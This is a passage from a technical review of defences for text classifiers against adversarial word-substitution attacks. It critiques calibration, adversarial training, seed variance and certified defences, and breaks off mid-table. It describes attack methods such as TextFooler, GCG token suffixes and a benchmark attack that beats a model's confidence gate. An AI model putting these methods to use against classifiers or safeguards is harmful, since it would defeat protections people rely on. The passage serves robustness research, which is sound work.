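H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the classifier is least certain. With two categories, it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. The paper attributes the variant's higher scores to this adjustment. On film reviews with DeBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 47.84% to 49.44%. A temperature change of at most 3.5% seems a weak explanation for that gain, and the paper's tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

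### Flooding and label smoothing

Two other defences in the benchmark try to prevent overconfidence during training. One of them, *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), keeps the training loss near a chosen "flood" level by pushing it back up whenever it falls below. A loss of 0.1, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the correct label.

*Flooding-X* appeared two years before the warning about miscalibration in text classifiers. Its method showed little apparent gain in robustness in Wang and Lin's benchmark, so there was little for calibration to remove. On film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose by 1.5 points with BERT and 1.0 with RoBERTa, but fell by 3.3 with DeBERTa.

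Wang and Lin cite earlier research as evidence that flooding is ineffective. But Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, report that adding flooding to three kinds of adversarial training improved robustness further. Flooding may therefore help when combined with adversarial training, even if it does little alone.

With two categories and a coefficient of 0.1, label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct label from 1 to 0.95, equivalent to a gap of 2.9 between the two logits. A coefficient of 0.5 lowers the target to 0.75 and the gap to 1.1. Wang and Lin chose among coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5. On film reviews, ordinary label smoothing raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 9.7 points with BERT, 14.1 with RoBERTa and 7.5 with DeBERTa.

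Wang and Lin describe no calibration for these results either. Logit gaps of 1 to 3 should give an attack usable scores, so rounding is less likely to explain these gains than those from training at a high temperature. But the gaps on test texts can differ from the training targets, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* found gradient masking in models trained with label smoothing. Calibrating the models before the attack would show whether the gains hold.

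### Large language models as classifiers

Neither Raina et al. nor Wang and Lin included large language models in their attack tests, partly because smaller fine-tuned networks classified clean texts more accurately. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, Mistral-7B reached 88.92% accuracy with five examples in its prompt, almost equal to DeBERTa's 88.96%. On AG News it reached 94.01%, slightly above DeBERTa's 93.75%. Wang and Lin also point out that results for language models depend on the wording of the prompt, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

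*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested how attacks affect the confidence that models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B state in their answers. One prompting method made the models much less overconfident but no harder to fool, as attacks caused more errors and larger changes in stated confidence with this method than with others. If a model tends to state its confidence in round numbers, those numbers could also hide an attack's small effects.

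*JevAdvBench* (2026) tests Jev, a model designed to make calibrated decisions. Traditional attacks that swap synonyms or add distracting sentences barely affected it. The benchmark instead lets an attacker write the description of the situation that Jev judges, and searches for versions that change a correct decision to a wrong one. It also attacks the confidence gate, a safeguard that withholds a decision when the model is too uncertain. An attack that makes Jev confidently wrong would get past it.

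Neither study addresses quite the same problem as Raina and colleagues, who rescaled the logits and ran the same attack again. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment yet on a language model used as a classifier. Researchers could run one on any model with public weights by treating the logits of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", as the classifier's scores.

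## Adversarial training that depends on the random seed and the settings

Adversarial training on word embeddings has a problem with overconfidence, and its benefit can also vary enormously from one training run to the next. In one test, retraining the same classifier with different random seeds gave accuracies from 0.53% to 26.40% under TextFooler attacks, while clean accuracy stayed within half a point. Small changes to the training settings can have similarly large effects.

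### Perturbing the embeddings

A network starts by looking up an embedding for each word or word piece in a text. Together these embeddings form a matrix, X. Adversarial training adds a second matrix of the same shape, δ, and looks for the small δ that raises the loss most. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, builds it up in steps:

δₜ₊₁ = Π [ δₜ + α × g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ ]

Here g(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and α is the step size. The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The projection Π shrinks the perturbation back to norm ε whenever its norm exceeds ε. Training then changes the network's weights to lower the loss on X + δ.

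Dividing by ‖g(δₜ)‖ gives every step the same length. This is separate from normalising the gradient that updates the weights, which caused the overconfidence described in the previous section.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "great" at (0.90, 0.40) and "grand" at (0.50, 0.70). These points are 0.5 apart. If α is 0.1 and the gradient points towards "grand", the first step moves "great" to (0.82, 0.46). The network can process this point like any other embedding, even though no word has it. If ε is 0.25, the third step would exceed that limit, so the projection pulls the point back to (0.70, 0.55), halfway between the two words, and the search never reaches "grand".

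*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits the text, because it can make changes that no word swap could produce. That is true only if ε is large enough to include the real swaps too. In one of the paper's checks, the limit was 1% of the norm of the text's embedding matrix. For a 43-word text with embeddings of equal length, applying the whole change to one word would move its embedding by 6.6% of its length. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by 32% of their length, so a limit this small probably excludes most synonyms.

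### What FreeLB and InfoBERT add

PGD is slow because each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinarily only the finished perturbation contributes to the weight update. But each backward pass can also provide the gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost, and earlier methods had already used this to speed up adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues built on those methods. FreeLB saves the gradients from each step and updates the weights once, using the average over all K steps:

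min over θ of E [ (1/K) × Σ L(θ, X + δₜ, y) ], summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

The network therefore learns from the random starting perturbation and the points along the search. Zhu and colleagues wanted FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, not resistance to attacks. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. They did not test it against attacks that swap words.

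Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two terms to the training objective, with or without FreeLB. Both use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

maximise I(Y; T) − nβ Σ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σ I(Tₖ; Z)

I(Y; T) is the information that the word features T carry about the correct label Y. The second term penalises features that retain too much detail about each of the n input words, since an attacker might exploit that detail. The third ties the representation of the whole sentence, Z, to "anchor" words. InfoBERT chooses these by ranking words by the size of the loss gradient. It leaves out words with very large gradients, which an attacker can easily exploit, and words with very small ones, such as punctuation, which carry little information about the label. The coefficients α and β set the strength of the two added terms; this α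 is not PGD's step size.

Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool other BERT and RoBERTa networks, but did not run TextFooler against InfoBERT itself. The table shows accuracy on altered examples from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of these networks used FreeLB.

| Network tested | Network that TextFooler attacked | Ordinary training | InfoBERT |
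|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 56.6% | 59.8% |

InfoBERT's gain is large only on texts that TextFooler made by attacking an ordinary network of the same type. The attack selected those texts because they fooled such a network, so almost any change in training would probably correct some of the errors. On texts made against the other type of network, the gain was 0.5 points for BERT and 3.2 for RoBERTa. Adding FreeLB to InfoBERT gave BERT a larger gain on the texts made against RoBERTa, raising accuracy to 52.6%, but FreeLB alone reached 50.5%.

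### Three runs of the same method

For *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon and colleagues trained each defence three times on IMDb reviews, changing only the random seed. The seed determines, among other things, the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training texts. The table shows accuracy under attack by TextFooler. Moon and colleagues published the lowest, highest and average scores, from which the middle score can be calculated. RSMI is their own defence, which adds noise and masks words.

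| Network and method | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, FreeLB | 0.47% | 1.30% | 10.50% | 4.09% | 92.36–92.53% |
| BERT, InfoBERT | 0.53% | 9.01% | 26.40% | 11.98% | 92.44–92.90% |
| BERT, RSMI | 54.77% | 55.90% | 56.40% | 55.69% | 91.07–92.20% |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB | 0.23% | 10.10% | 17.30% | 9.21% | 93.05–94.24% |
| RoBERTa, InfoBERT | 3.17% | 4.83% | 7.60% | 5.20% | 94.05–94.24% |
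| RoBERTa, RSMI | 69.50% | 70.10% | 73.40% | 71.00% | 91.80–92.40% |

These differences do not show up in clean accuracy. InfoBERT's three BERT classifiers have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary reviews, but one withstands TextFooler about fifty times as often as another.

The main results table in the same paper gives only the best of the three runs for each of these methods. It lists InfoBERT at 26.40%, more than 20 points above undefended BERT at 5.90%. InfoBERT's average gain over the three runs is about six points, and one run did worse than undefended BERT. For FreeLB on BERT, two of the three runs and the average were worse than the undefended model. However, Moon and colleagues give only one figure for the undefended model, whose accuracy may also vary between runs.

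Reporting the best run can also create a ranking that the data don't support. On BERT, InfoBERT's best run beats FreeLB's by 15.9 points, but their averages differ by 7.9 points, and with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 8.3. On RoBERTa, FreeLB leads, again by less than one standard error. Choosing the best run can't explain RSMI's lead, because its worst result on BERT is more than twice InfoBERT's best. The doubts about RSMI concern how its randomness affects the attack.

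The paper's text attributes InfoBERT's standard deviation of 13.19 points to AG News, but the table of runs is labelled IMDb. The table's label is almost certainly right, because the highest InfoBERT score in the table, 26.40%, matches the main result for IMDb, while the main result for AG News is 19.90%.

#### How much could the choice of test texts matter?

Researchers usually attack a random sample of test texts because attacks are slow, so some variation comes from which texts they happen to draw. If the true accuracy is p and the sample contains n texts, the standard error is

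√( p × (1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 texts, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 points at 30% accuracy and 0.9 points at 10%. For InfoBERT on BERT, sampling error would account for less than 1% of the variance between runs, even if each run had used a new sample of texts.

Moon and colleagues say they attacked 1,000 texts unless they state otherwise, but exactly 1,000 texts would give scores in multiples of 0.1%, and some of the lowest scores don't fit. A score of 0.53%, for example, needs at least 187 texts. With only 187 texts, the standard error at 30% accuracy would be 3.4 points, still far too small to explain a range of almost 26 points.

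The formula is also a rough check on single-run comparisons elsewhere. If two defences each keep about 40% accuracy on separate samples of 1,000 texts, their scores must differ by more than four points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. The required gap is usually smaller when both are tested on the same texts. Neither calculation accounts for the random seed, which mattered much more than sampling error in these experiments.

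### The limit on the perturbation

Li and colleagues varied ε in their benchmark and found the usual limit of 0.01 much too small for their purposes. The table gives accuracy under two attacks, apparently on AG News.

| Method | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
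| PGD | None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| FreeLB | None | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Raising PGD's limit from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled its accuracy under TextFooler without reducing clean accuracy. Almost any new defence would therefore look good in a paper that used PGD at the smaller limit as a baseline. The ranking of PGD and FreeLB also depends on the limit. Under TextFooler, FreeLB's accuracy is 8.7 points higher than PGD's at 0.01 but 7.5 points lower at 0.1.

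Removing the limit altogether has the same effect as setting it to 1. Each step adds at most α to the perturbation's size, so after t steps

‖δₜ‖ ≤ t × α

If the number of steps times the step size (t × α) is less than the limit ε, the projection never changes the perturbation. The scores for a limit of 1 and for no limit match to the last decimal, as they should if Li and colleagues used the same seed for both, so the match doesn't show how stable the results are across seeds.

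In the main benchmark, PGD kept 24.8% accuracy under TextFooler and 39.4% under BERT-Attack, 3.0 and 7.9 points higher than at the limit of 0.01 above. Li and colleagues say the main results use each method's original settings. The gap under BERT-Attack is too large for sampling error alone, but it could come from different settings or another training run.

### FreeLB++

Li and colleagues built their own defence, FreeLB++, on this finding. It is FreeLB without the projection, so the number and size of the steps determine how far the perturbation can go. When they varied the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at five, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and at ten for PGD without a limit.

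They suggest that a few steps explore too small a region around each text to prepare the classifier for a strong attack, and that too many steps produce embeddings so unlike those of real texts that training on them harms the classifier. This seems plausible, but they present it only as a possible explanation and did not measure how far the perturbed embeddings were from those of actual synonyms.

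The table shows how FreeLB++ compares with several other defences on AG News. RanMASK hides 90% of the words and averages logits.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
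| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

Under TextFooler and TextBugger, FreeLB++ leads every other defence in the benchmark by more than ten points. Under BERT-Attack, it ranks seventh of eleven. It trails plain FreeLB there by 2.1 points, which could be sampling error, but it also trails RanMASK by 7.7 points, which is too much to be sampling error. Removing the limit added 20 points under TextFooler and nothing under BERT-Attack.

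The choice of replacement words may explain the difference. In this benchmark, TextFooler and TextBugger took synonyms from the same set of word embeddings, while BERT-Attack used BERT's predictions in context. Larger perturbations might cover more of the synonyms without covering BERT's predictions. But PGD gained under both attacks when Li and colleagues raised its limit, so the choice of words can't fully explain the difference.

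On IMDb, FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under all three attacks, with 45.3% under TextFooler compared with 29.4% for FreeLB. Its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack was 39.9% to 38.5%, a difference of about one standard error, although Li and colleagues describe it as beating the other methods by a large margin under every attack. Li and colleagues also did not calibrate the classifiers' confidence before attacking them. After calibration, Raina and colleagues found gains of only about two points for ordinary PGD and FreeLB on a different dataset, so the larger gains of FreeLB++ need the same check.

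### A reported problem with reproducing FreeLB++

Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of their comparison, noting in a footnote that a reproducibility issue had been reported on GitHub. They don't say what the issue was or whether they tried to reproduce the results themselves, so the footnote is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the published scores are wrong.

The benchmark paper may confuse readers about the settings for FreeLB++. It gives the "step size" as 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDb when describing the experiments, but later treats 30 as the best number of steps. A step size of 30 would produce enormous perturbations, since a total perturbation of at most 1 was already enough to make the projection irrelevant in the experiment above. With no limit on the size of the perturbations, anyone who took the description literally would train a very different classifier.

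The two papers also give conflicting results for the methods tested in both. For BERT on IMDb, Li and colleagues measured 29.4% accuracy under TextFooler for FreeLB and 19.2% for InfoBERT. Moon and colleagues' best runs reversed the order, with 10.5% for FreeLB and 26.4% for InfoBERT. Li and colleagues let the attack change at most 10% of the words in each review, whereas Moon and colleagues used its default settings without extra limits. The looser limits could lower both scores, but they don't obviously explain why the order changed. The random seed could explain it, because FreeLB's three runs on BERT vary by 10 points and InfoBERT's by 26.

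### Why the runs differ so much

Zhu and colleagues trained each method five times on the GLUE tasks, and one of the five PGD runs failed to converge on a task that scores how similar two sentences are. They saw the same problem with another adversarial training method, and note that even ordinary training can be very unstable. But a run that fails to converge usually does badly on ordinary texts too, and the weakest runs in the IMDb test had normal clean accuracy, so a failure to converge doesn't explain them.

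The search for perturbations is also partly random. FreeLB starts from a random perturbation, and RoBERTa normally uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If different parts are off at each step, each step tries to increase the loss of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same parts switched off throughout each search. This raised the median score on three GLUE tasks by 0.5 to 1.8 points, but it reduced the spread between runs only slightly, and on only two of the tasks. These scores were on clean data, so the effect on the spread under attack remains unknown.

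The random starting point for PGD seems less important. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD on fully trained RoBERTa networks from 100 random perturbations and reached almost the same loss each time. The search was apparently reliable for those networks, but this is weak evidence about networks that are still being trained.

Training against a short search may also leave the loss rough around each text, so that a stronger attack still finds errors. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence of this from image classifiers. In a related test on language tasks, they used 2,000 PGD steps to find how far the loss could rise near each example. On a task about grammatical acceptability, the median rise was 0.0006 for an ordinary network, 0.0128 for a PGD-trained one and 0.0001 for one trained with FreeLB.

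The PGD-trained network's alarming result may be due to its lower confidence. Its median loss on clean examples was already 84 times as high as the ordinary network's, and a less confident classifier's loss rises faster for the same change in its logits, as the gradient formula in the section on distillation shows. FreeLB's result is harder to attribute to confidence, because its clean loss was slightly higher than the ordinary network's and yet rose less. FreeLB therefore seems to make the classifier steadier very close to each text.

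The explanation that best fits all the results is that training controls the classifier's behaviour only within that small neighbourhood. Many networks could label the training texts correctly and remain steady nearby, yet differ in how they respond to real synonyms farther away. Chance would decide which of these networks a run produces. This would explain why clean accuracy stays the same while accuracy under attack varies, and why raising PGD's limit helped. If so, a larger limit should also narrow the spread between seeds, but no one seems to have tested that.

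Differences in confidence could also contribute. A run with 26% accuracy under attack may have fewer errors for TextFooler to find than one with 0.5%, or its confidence scores may just give TextFooler less information to guide its search. Moon and colleagues don't report each run's confidence or its accuracy after calibration. Rescaling the logits of all three classifiers and repeating the attack would distinguish the two explanations.

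Adversarial training that perturbs embeddings can still give stable results. RSMI also adds a gradient-based perturbation to the embeddings during training, but its runs differed by less than four points. Its added noise, masking or averaging over many copies may explain this stability, but Moon and colleagues did not repeat the seed test with each part removed.

### Larger classifiers

Most of these experiments used networks with 110 to 355 million parameters (adjustable weights). In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training in classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models. They trained on altered texts rather than perturbed embeddings, so their results don't show whether FreeLB or InfoBERT becomes more stable in larger models.

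The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for those tokens, tests them, keeps the best one and repeats. Unlike synonym swaps, the added tokens can be gibberish. In each round of training, the researchers attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new adversarial examples, added them to a growing pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

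Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDb, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results for TextFooler and A2T, a faster word-swapping attack. As models grew, the average attack success rate fell for BERT and RoBERTa but rose for GPT-2.

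Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more computing time. On spam detection, when the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing to restore a 2% success rate. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

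The results for attacks not used in training were less consistent:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens without using gradients | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; large models benefited less |
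| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No size gained reliable protection |

The protection against BEAST suggests that training did more than hide the gradients, since BEAST doesn't need them. But moving GCG's ten tokens from the end of the text to the start defeated the defence, even in the largest classifiers. Howe and colleagues ran that test with a single seed because it took a lot of computation.

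Turbal and colleagues also tried a much lighter form of adversarial training, in which adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. They trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, then attacked it with A2T on all three. Compared with training on clean texts alone, the attack's final success rate fell from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but rose from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech.

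Howe and colleagues point out that searching for perturbations inside the network takes less compute than GCG and might therefore shift the balance towards defenders, but they did not test this. A useful experiment would be to train large classifiers with such a method under several seeds and attack each one with real word swaps.

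## Defences built on a known list of synonyms

PGD and FreeLB train a classifier on small regions around each word's embedding, and those regions may contain no other word. Several other defences prepare the classifier for exactly the replacements in a list of synonyms for each word. Some come with a proof that no combination of listed synonyms will change a given prediction. But these defences lose much of their benefit when an attacker takes synonyms from a different list.

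### A box around the synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adapted interval bound propagation from image classifiers to text. The method calculates a range that must contain the classifier's output for every version of a text allowed by the paper's synonym lists. Testing each version separately would be infeasible, since a typical IMDb review had about 10³¹ of them.

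For each word, the method takes the embeddings of the word and its synonyms and finds the lowest and highest value in each dimension. These ranges form a box that contains all the embeddings. The method then passes the ranges through the network, layer by layer. In a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the lowest possible output uses the low end of a range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative.

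Suppose a very simple classifier gives "a truly great film" a logit gap of 3.0, as in the earlier examples. Each word's embedding has two numbers, x and y, and the word adds 3x − 2y to the gap. The synonym list allows "grand" or "fine" to replace "great", and "really" to replace "truly". The words "a" and "film" cannot change, and together with a constant they add 1.1 to the gap.

| Word | Embedding (x, y) | Added to the gap |
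|---|---|---|
| great | (0.90, 0.40) | 1.9 |
| grand | (0.50, 0.70) | 0.1 |
| fine | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.2 |
| truly | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.0 |
| really | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.1 |

The box for "great" runs from 0.40 to 0.90 in x and from 0.40 to 0.70 in y, so its lowest contribution is 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.70 = −0.2. The same calculation for "truly" gives 3 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.3. Therefore

lowest possible gap = −0.2 − 0.3 + 1.1 = 0.6

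The result is above zero, which proves that all six allowed versions get a positive label. The bound is too low, though, because the smallest gap among the real versions is 1.2, for "a truly grand film". The calculation combined the x of "fine" with the y of "grand", and no word has both values. If the fixed part were 0.3 instead of 1.1, the bound would be −0.2 and the method would fail to certify the text, even though no listed swap could change its label.

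The error grows as the ranges pass through more layers. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its own bounds tight, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss that the ranges allow

where κ sets the balance between the two. They also added a trainable layer before the boxes, so that the network could rearrange the embeddings to fit boxes better. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

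The table shows their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb reviews. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines them. Certified accuracy is the share of texts with both a correct label and a certificate.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped synonyms added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
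| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures in each row, so a weak search can have inflated the last network's measured accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The bounds are not very informative for the other two networks, which were not trained to keep the ranges narrow. The protection lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

### Why obstruction cannot produce a certificate

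Voting, noise and extreme confidence can stop an attack from finding an adversarial example that exists. They don't help a classifier get a certificate, because the calculation behind a certificate covers every allowed text, including any that an attack would miss.

The classifier in the earlier sections gives "a really grand film" a gap of −0.2. If both swaps are on the list, any correctly calculated range for that classifier must include −0.2, so its lower end is below zero. Dividing the logits by 0.01 hides the error from TextFooler, but it only changes −0.2 to −20, so the text still gets no certificate.

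A certificate holds only if its mathematics is right, and the formula for RSMI's guarantee in embedding distance is wrong. Certificates for randomised classifiers also depend on a sample of randomly altered copies of the text, so they hold only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

### Training inside the convex hull

A box includes many points that lie far from any listed word, especially when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the listed embeddings. It consists of their weighted averages:

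point = Σ βⱼeⱼ, where every βⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ βⱼ = 1

Here eⱼ is the embedding of the j-th word on the list and βⱼ is its weight. For "great", "grand" and "fine", the hull is a triangle that excludes the box's troublesome corner at (0.40, 0.70). But nobody has an efficient way to compute exactly how a deep network transforms a hull, so the two defences that use hulls search them for harmful points and offer no certificate.

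*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced DNE, a defence built on a known list of synonyms. During training, DNE replaces each word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. It draws the weights at random, then follows the gradient to weights that raise the loss. At prediction time, it averages the results for several copies of the text, each made with random weights. An attacker may already have replaced "great" with "grand" by then, so DNE would draw the copies around "grand", whose synonyms may not be on the list for "great". To account for this, DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms in each weighted average.

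Under the genetic attack, removing this extension reduced DNE's accuracy on IMDb from 75.4% to 30.4%. Removing the gradient search instead reduced it to 40.8%, and using a single copy at prediction time reduced it only to 66.0%. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from training, not from randomness that could obstruct the attack.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, proposed the other, ASCC. It searches for the most harmful weighted blend of synonyms, favouring blends that put nearly all the weight on one word because a real attacker has to choose a single word. An LSTM trained this way kept 79.0% accuracy on IMDb under the genetic attack, compared with 1.0% after ordinary training. BERT's accuracy under the attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

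Much of ASCC's benefit seems to come from its embeddings. When Dong and colleagues put them into a new LSTM and trained the rest of the network normally, the model kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for standard embeddings. ASCC's training has probably moved listed synonyms closer together, so swapping them changes the input less. That would be a real improvement, but a synonym missing from the list could still be far from the word it replaces.

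A simpler defence would give all connected synonyms the same embedding, so that substitutions from the list could not change the classifier's prediction. But the classifier would also be unable to tell many opposites apart. Jia and colleagues found that this approach would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues measured its accuracy on IMDb at 71.3%, with or without an attack.

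Without a certificate, it can be hard to tell how much random synonym substitution improves robustness. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) replaced random words with synonyms during training and again at prediction time, then classified one altered copy. An LSTM's accuracy on IMDb under PWWS rose from 26.3% to 82.2%. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar method that combined the scores of several copies. Its accuracy was 37.7% under PWWS and 8.1% under the genetic attack. The two experiments differ in other ways, but combining copies makes the scores steadier, which would help an attack here as it did against random masking.

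### SAFER's proof from overlapping lists

SAFER classifies many copies of a text with randomly swapped words. It comes with a certificate whose proof doesn't depend on the network's structure. Suppose that "great" and "grand" each have 100 possible random swaps and share 90 of them. Replacing "great" with "grand" can then affect the result only through the other 10% of the draws.

For each word, Ye and colleagues find the smallest overlap, q, between its swap list and that of any synonym the attacker may use. If the attacker may change all L words, no label's share of the votes can move by more than

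Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

The certificate holds if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. With overlaps of 0.90 for "great", 0.95 for "truly" and 1 for the other words, Q is 0.145. The lead must exceed 0.29, so a vote of 65% to 35% would be just enough.

Long texts need much higher overlaps. No lead can exceed 1, so the product of the overlaps must be above one-half. For a review of 215 words, that requires an average overlap of more than 99.7%. SAFER can reach this because a word with fewer than 100 connected synonyms gets all of them as possible swaps, and so does each of those synonyms, which makes their lists identical and the overlap exactly 1.

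This also explains why the length of the swap lists matters. Using a convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified 65.58% of IMDb reviews with at most 20 swaps per word and 81.16% with at most 100. With 1,000, they could certify almost every correctly classified review, but clean accuracy fell from 88.09% to 67.54% because the swaps included too many unrelated words.

### When the attacker uses another list

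Ye and colleagues used their defence, SAFER, with BERT to certify 87.35% of IMDb reviews, and they conclude that accuracy under attack must be at least that high. This holds only for attacks that stay within their synonym table. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, SAFER had 39.5% accuracy on IMDb under TextFooler. The results are compatible because the benchmark's attacker used a different synonym list and its version of SAFER averaged logits instead of counting votes.

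In the small interval calculation, one unlisted synonym is enough to change the label. If an attacker replaces "great" with "superb", which isn't on the list and has the embedding (0.10, 0.80), the new word adds −1.3 to the gap. "A truly superb film" then has a gap of −0.2 and gets a negative label. The proof is still correct for the six listed versions, but it doesn't cover this one. Adding "superb" to the list would lower the bound to −0.5 and remove the certificate.

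A defence can lose accuracy when the attacker uses the same synonym list but filters it differently. Jia and colleagues allowed only swaps that a language model scored as plausible in context, and their 74.2% certified accuracy applies only to those swaps. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the filter, a convolutional network trained with interval bounds scored 70.9% under the genetic attack, down from 75.0% and below the certified figure.

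Li and colleagues measured how the choice of synonym list affects three defences on AG News. They attacked each defence with TextFooler, once when it used the attacker's own synonyms and once when it used a separate list. Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under attack. The last column shows each defence's gain over that figure with the separate list as a fraction of its gain with the attacker's list.

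| Defence | Accuracy with the attacker's list | Accuracy with a separate list | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 46% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 37% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 46% |

More than half of each gain disappeared. The losses were more uneven under TextBugger, where SAFER kept 55% of its gain, DNE 25% and ASCC 65%. The losses are too large for sampling error to explain, although Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

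The attacker's list came from counter-fitted vectors, the synonym-adjusted embeddings that TextFooler normally uses. The defenders' list came from GloVe, a widely used set of ordinary embeddings in which a word's neighbours can include its opposites. The defenders' list was therefore probably worse, as well as different. A good synonym list that differed from the attacker's might have preserved more of the gain.

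Li and colleagues found that 69.70% of the words in the defenders' list had entries in the attacker's list. For those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. But a defender needs to know how many of the attacker's synonyms the defence covers. If the defender lists eight synonyms for a word and the attacker lists 50, a 73% overlap means the defence covers about six of the 50, or 12%. The published figures don't show how close the experiment came to this example.

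These defences still give some protection against substitutions outside their list. BERT-Attack generates its replacements from the context, so no defender can know them in advance. In the main benchmark, where the defenders used their separate list, accuracy under BERT-Attack was 42.4% with DNE, 39.3% with SAFER and 32.7% with ASCC, compared with 27.2% for undefended BERT.

### Certifying the number of changed words

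RanMASK does not need a list of synonyms, because its certificate limits only how many words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues designed it this way because they considered it unrealistic for a defender to know how the attacker generates synonyms.

SAFER and interval bounds guarantee robustness even if an attacker changes every word in a text, provided each replacement is a listed synonym, whereas RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement words but only in a few places. The published certified accuracies therefore measure robustness to different attacks.

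| Method | Texts | Changes that the proof covers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
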